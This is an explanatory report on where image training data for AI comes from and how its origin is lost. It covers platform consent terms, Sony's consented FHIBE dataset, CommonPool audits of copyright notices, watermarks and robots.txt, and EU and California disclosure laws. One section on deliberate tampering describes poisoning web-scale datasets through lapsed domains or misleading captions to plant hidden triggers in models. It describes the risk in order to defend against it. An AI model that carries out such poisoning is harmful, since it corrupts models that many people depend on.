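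The Cologne judges also allowed Meta to use sensitive information that users had posted about themselves, such as health data. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable". The judges held that, for people who appear in someone else's post, the ban on using sensitive data takes effect only when those people ask for removal, which they can do only if they know about the post.

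Meta has an objection form, but says it may still use information about people who have objected if they appear in another user's public photo or caption. Someone who wants to stay out of the training data therefore has to rely on other users not to include them in public posts. An objection made after training also doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

Pinterest's terms from April 2025 allow it to train its models, including the image generator Pinterest Canvas, on users' pins, however old they are. Users can turn this off in their settings. But the person who pinned a picture controls the setting, and often that person neither took the picture nor appears in it.

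Photobucket, an older photo-hosting site with about 13 billion photos and videos, negotiated in 2024 to license them to AI companies. A lawsuit filed in Colorado that December alleges that Photobucket treated inactive users who ignored its emails as having accepted new terms that included the use of biometric data. The suit also seeks to represent people who never had an account but appear in the photos.

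The licence on a Flickr photo affects outsiders' use of it more than any account setting does. None of the four companies' arrangements requires the uploader to ask everyone in a photo to agree, and get their agreement, before a developer trains on it.

### A collection built on consent

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), for which the researchers sought consent from everyone pictured. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Contractors recruited adults to submit pictures of themselves, taken for the project or earlier, and paid them at least the local minimum wage, with a median payment of 12 times that. Anyone else in a picture was also asked to sign a consent form. If they didn't, the researchers used an image generator to paint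 over them.

The people pictured also supplied many of the labels, such as their pronouns, their ancestry and what they were doing. These are user-written labels in a sense, but the participants knew what the labels were for.

According to Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, participants agreed that Sony could share their images and biometric information publicly so that developers could test AI systems for bias. The recruitment messages warned of possible misuse, including deepfakes. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony has 30 days to act on a withdrawal request, and tells everyone who downloaded the old version to delete it. Participants also accepted that withdrawing wouldn't affect systems or publications that had already used their data.

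FHIBE is for testing models. Its terms forbid training on it, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias, so its participants have not consented to general model training, which is what most web collections are used for. Sony also excluded residents of California and of three states with biometric privacy laws: Illinois, Texas and Washington.

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 submitted images, or $10.75 each, and spent another $450,000 on checking, legal work and its data platform. These figures exclude the time of 25 researchers and managers. At $10.75 per image, a dataset the size of LAION-5B, with 5.85 billion images, would cost about $63 billion.

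Those totals are probably too high for pretraining, which doesn't need FHIBE's detailed labels. Xiang and colleagues cite GeoDE, a collection of everyday objects without people, which cost $1.08 per image. Many web images also show nobody. In LAION-400M, about 29 percent had a person large enough for Girrbach and colleagues to label. If a billion-image collection had the same share of people, and the two prices held, it would cost

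0.29 × $10.75 billion + 0.71 × $1.08 billion ≈ $3.9 billion

Prices might fall with scale, or rise as recruiters run out of willing people. Payment can also attract fraud, and Xiang and colleagues removed submissions that looked suspicious.

Paying people to contribute photos doesn't produce the same pictures as collecting them from the web. FHIBE, a dataset of photos from paid, consenting participants, scored 69.6 on a measure of visual variety, compared with 86.2 for COCO and 151.2 for MIAP, both collected from the web. People who photograph themselves for a project tend to stand in the middle of the frame, close to the camera. A reunion album has more varied scenes partly because nobody was posing for a dataset, but a developer who wanted to use it with consent would have to find everyone at the reunion and ask them.

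## How the origin of an image is lost

Before a developer can ask permission to use a picture, someone has to work out who owns it. Web collections seldom contain enough information to do this. The information is lost gradually, as people and software copy pictures without copying all the details that came with them.

### One photo from upload to training

In an invented example, Ana photographs her dog asleep and uploads the picture to a photo-sharing site in 2019. Her page shows her user name, the date, the title "Rex on his sofa" and a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. The file's metadata includes a copyright field with her name. Many social platforms strip most metadata from uploads, which protects users' privacy but also removes the photographer's name.

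A pet blogger then copies the picture without crediting Ana and writes new alt text, "sleepy dog on a grey sofa".

| Step | What the next person receives | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Ana uploads the photo | Picture, user name, title, date, licence | Often the metadata |
| The blogger reposts it | Picture and new alt text | Ana's name, title, date and licence |
| A crawler archives the blog | The page's code, its address, the crawl date | Nothing yet, but later changes to the page won't appear |
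| A dataset maker extracts the pair | Image address and alt text | The blog's address and the rest of the page |
| A developer downloads the image | Whatever file is now at the image address | Certainty that it is still the same picture |
| The developer trains a model | The model | Any link to Ana's photo, unless the developer keeps records |

Ana's name and licence are lost before any AI developer is involved. The crawler's archive still has the blog's address. But according to Lee and colleagues, who audited CommonPool, the extraction software takes only the image element from a page's code and doesn't record which page it was on.

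An image often has a different address from the page that shows it. A pet lover's blog might have its own domain while its image files are on Amazon's storage service. Amazon's terms for that service don't show what the blogger allows, let alone what Ana allows. Lee and colleagues read the terms of the fifty domains that supply the most images to an English-language part of CommonPool. For 46.9 percent of the images from those domains, the terms specified no licence for the content, mostly because the domain only stored or delivered files for someone else.

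They recommend that dataset makers publish the page address too. In Ana's case, the address would lead only to the blogger. The audit has the same limit. Tracing true ownership was too difficult, so the researchers treated whoever put an image on a page as its owner.

### Copyright notices and watermarks

Some images keep a sign of ownership. Lee and colleagues searched for copyright information in about 47.7 million images with English captions from 1% of CommonPool.

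| Where they looked | Images with copyright information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 98,555 | 0.21% |
| Text visible in the picture | 38,697 | 0.08% |
| Copyright field in the metadata | 1.09 million | 2.28% |
| Any of the three | 1.22 million | 2.55% |

Scaled up a hundredfold, this gives about 122 million English-captioned images with copyright information in the full collection. Almost no image had this information in more than one place, and most of it is in the metadata, which a list of links and captions doesn't include. A developer who checks only captions would therefore miss over 90 percent of these cases.

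Not all of the 122 million images carry a refusal of permission, because the search terms included Creative Commons licences and any entry in the copyright field counted. The other images are not free to use either. A copyright notice mainly makes it harder for a developer to claim ignorance in court.

Watermarks are more common. The researchers examined 955 random CommonPool images by eye and found watermarks on 106, or 11 percent. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 9 and 13 percent. In a similar check of 1,308 LAION-5B images, they found watermarks on 13 percent.

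Software is bad at finding watermarks. LAION-5B comes with an automatic watermark score for each image, but at the usual threshold about two thirds of the images it flagged had no watermark, and it missed about half of the images that had one. Another detector had a precision of 97 percent on a standard test and 43 percent on CommonPool. Part of that drop is expected when watermarks are rarer. Half of the standard test's images have watermarks, and with the same error rates on a collection where only 11 percent do, precision would fall to about 83 percent. The rest of the drop seems to come mainly from pictures of signs, packaging and other text, which the detectors mistook for watermarks.

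### Sites that forbid scraping

Website owners can also object in their terms of service. About 60 percent of the images from the fifty largest domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping, or automated bulk downloading. The terms covering 57.1 percent of the images prohibit scraping but don't mention AI, and those covering another 3.2 percent prohibit both scraping and AI use. A third of the images came from sites that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes.

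The fifty domains account for a little under half of the English-captioned images that Lee and colleagues could download, so the 60 percent is roughly a quarter of those images. An unknown number of images from smaller sites, whose terms nobody read, may also be covered by prohibitions. The researchers presumably read the 2025 terms, so some of the prohibitions may be newer than the crawl.

Terms of service are written for people, but a site can also publish instructions for crawlers in a text file called robots.txt, which lists programs by name and the parts of the site they should avoid. The lines "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /" mean that OpenAI's crawler should stay away from the whole site. An asterisk in place of the name covers every program without its own entry. The file works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it, because it doesn't block access.

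Lee and colleagues checked these files at the addresses where the images were stored. The table covers about 1.1 million images for which they found usable rules.

| Program named in the file | Images covered | Share from sites that exclude it completely |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| Any program (asterisk) | 475,139 | 3.9% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 353,324 | 88.8% |
| googlebot-image (Google's image search) | 224,268 | 0% |
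| claudebot (Anthropic) | 224,200 | 100% |

Site owners evidently want search engines to find their pictures but don't want AI companies to use them. The usual software for downloading CommonPool doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or CCBot, so a rule against those crawlers doesn't apply to it, even if a developer wants the pictures for the purpose the site owner meant to prevent.

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, yet about 314,000 of the images were at addresses that exclude its crawler completely. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages. Or the rule may never have applied, because Common Crawl had visited the page and not the separate address where the image was stored. In either case the link stays on the list, and every new user of the list downloads from a site that excludes Common Crawl's crawler.

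Ana can't use robots.txt because she runs neither site. Lee and colleagues therefore call for a single way for owners to state their wishes about AI training, preferably one that requires developers to get permission before using a picture.

### Dead links, replaced pictures and deletion

A list of links also goes out of date. CommonPool's makers downloaded every image when they compiled the collection, released in 2023. By 2025, Lee and colleagues could retrieve only 98.3 million of the 128 million images in their larger sample, or 77 percent. Some of the others may still be online, on servers that refused the download. Still, two developers who download the same list two years apart train on noticeably different data, and neither can fully reproduce the other's results.

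A link that still works may lead to a different picture from the one the caption described. For example, if a blog's hosting company reuses the address of a dog photo for a banner advertisement, anyone who downloads the image later will get the advertisement paired with the caption "sleepy dog on a grey sofa".

If Ana deletes her original, the blogger's copy stays online, and models already trained on the picture don't change. LAION-5B's withdrawal likewise left existing models unchanged. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the picture, but this is expensive, and the developer has to find the picture first. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is hard to verify that these remove all of a picture's influence.

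### Deliberate tampering

The same weakness lets someone corrupt a training set on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. A person who gains control of an address on the list, for example after its owner lets the domain lapse, can put a different picture there. Someone can also post misleading pairs of images and captions before a crawl. The aim may be to make a model connect a word with the wrong thing, or to plant a hidden trigger, a pattern that changes the model's behaviour only when it appears. Lee and colleagues note that anyone who downloads from such a list takes on this risk, and cite research by Carlini and others that found it practical to poison web-scale collections.

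Some artists defend themselves by altering their pictures with software such as Nightshade, from the University of Chicago. The changes are hard for people to see but mislead a model trained on many such pictures.

Dataset makers can guard against replaced files by publishing a hash for each picture, a short code that software calculates from the file's exact contents. If the downloaded file gives a different code, the developer discards it. This check also discards files with harmless changes, such as photos a site has compressed again, and it cannot detect tampering that happened before the dataset maker saw the picture. Similarity filters may catch a picture that plainly doesn't fit its caption, but a careful attacker would choose one that fits.

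### AI-generated pictures with human captions

Since about 2022, many people have posted pictures made by image generators, often with ordinary captions and no mention of AI. YFCC100M, which ends in 2014, contains almost none. CommonPool, whose crawls end in 2022, should contain few. A developer who crawls the web again to avoid the dead links in older datasets therefore gets more generated pictures.

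A caption may describe a generated image well and still teach a model something false. If someone posts one of DALL-E 3's inaccurate birds under the name of the species they asked for, the pair may pass a similarity filter, and the next model would then learn the wrong plumage for that species.

Estimates of the share of online pictures that are AI-generated come from narrow samples. Ricker and colleagues reported in 2024 that 0.052 percent of nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures, or about 7,800, were AI-generated. Profile pictures differ from pictures in ordinary posts, and generators have become far more popular since, so the figure is a poor guide to what a crawler would collect in 2026.

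Content credentials could help identify generated pictures. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program writes a record of how it made or changed the picture, including any use of AI. It adds a hash of the picture and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the record and whether the picture or the record has changed since.

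A provenance record with a valid signature can still be false. A camera will sign a photo of a screen that shows a generated image, and a person can enter someone else's name as the author. The record also can't prove that the people in the picture agreed to anything. A missing record is even weaker evidence of an image's origin, since most older photos never had one and a screenshot removes it. Some systems add an invisible watermark to the image so that software can find a lost record.

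Preparing a dataset can also destroy credentials, because download software often shrinks pictures to save space and the new file no longer matches the signed hash. For Ana's name to reach a developer, her site and the blogger would both have to keep the record, and the dataset maker would have to read it before resizing the picture.

### The EU's training-data summary

Lawmakers have tried to recover some of this information from developers. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models placed on the EU market since August 2, 2025 must publish a summary of each model's training content. Providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name large public datasets, describe their crawlers and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped,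 by amount of content. Smaller companies may list fewer domains.

Developers don't have to list individual works, which the European Commission considered too detailed for a summary. The Commission only recommends that they answer questions about domains missing from the list. According to its *General FAQ*, providers of older models may explain gaps in the information if they can't fill them, or could do so only with disproportionate effort. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

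Ana might learn from a summary that a model was trained on CommonPool. She would still have to find the link to her dog's picture among 12.8 billion links, with an address and a caption she has never seen. A list of domains may not help her if the largest ones are storage services.

Many summaries contain less than the template requires. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, grades summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people with rights in the data. It covers 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that appear to need one but for which the researchers found none. These are some of the grades for image generators.

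| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| FIBO (Bria AI) | B+ | A+ |
| Firefly (Adobe) | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 (Black Forest Labs) | B | C |
| GPT Images 2.0 (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image (Meta) | C | D+ |
| Midjourney's image and video models | D | D+ |

The researchers graded the documents using their own scoring method, and the grades do not measure whether the training was lawful. Bria and Adobe, which have the highest usefulness grades here, promote their generators as trained on licensed pictures, so they have less to fear from disclosure.

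When enforcement began in August 2026, the same group had found 39 summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't give the version, which outsiders need to look up the pages. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission said on September 1 it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, which could be a first step towards formal investigations.

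### California's AB 2013 and AB 412

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, when the developer collected the data, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers systems released since 2022, with no exemption for small companies. It doesn't require a searchable list of works, and OpenAI's disclosure names only broad categories such as public material and data from partners.

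Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). xAI also argues that the state is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI.

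A second California bill, AB 412, would have let copyright owners ask developers whether particular works were in their training data. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an owner would submit the works' registration numbers. The developer would have 30 days to search its training data, including for cropped or resized copies, and list any matches. If it failed to do so, it would have another 30 days to comply before the owner could sue for $1,000 per day of delay or actual damages, whichever was higher.

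Supporters of California's AB 412 argued that artists had no affordable way to learn whether a model was trained on a specific work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) accepts that the only way is to file a lawsuit, which many artists can't pay for. According to CalMatters, the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a hearing that the bill did not regulate whether or how developers could train models.

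The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that compliance was practically impossible. EFF's Mullin (2026) writes in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that the bill "demands information that often does not exist". The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, and it may register photos in groups with little detail about each one. Some Flickr images may be registered and others not, with nothing on the page to show which (EFF, 2026).

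That objection is strong against a duty to identify every registered work in a training set, which is how EFF read the May 28 version. It is weaker against the final text, under which the owner would supply the registration number and the developer would only have to check its own records. But some difficulty remains, because a registration number doesn't show what a photo looks like and the owner wouldn't have to provide a copy suitable for training. A developer that had kept only a list of links might find that a quarter of the pictures were no longer available to compare.

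AB 412 would have helped Ana only if she had registered her photo. It also would have exempted models trained entirely on free public datasets, including any trained only on CommonPool. A Senate committee held the bill back on August 13, 2026, and the legislative session has since ended, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms. Its supporters would have to introduce a new bill.
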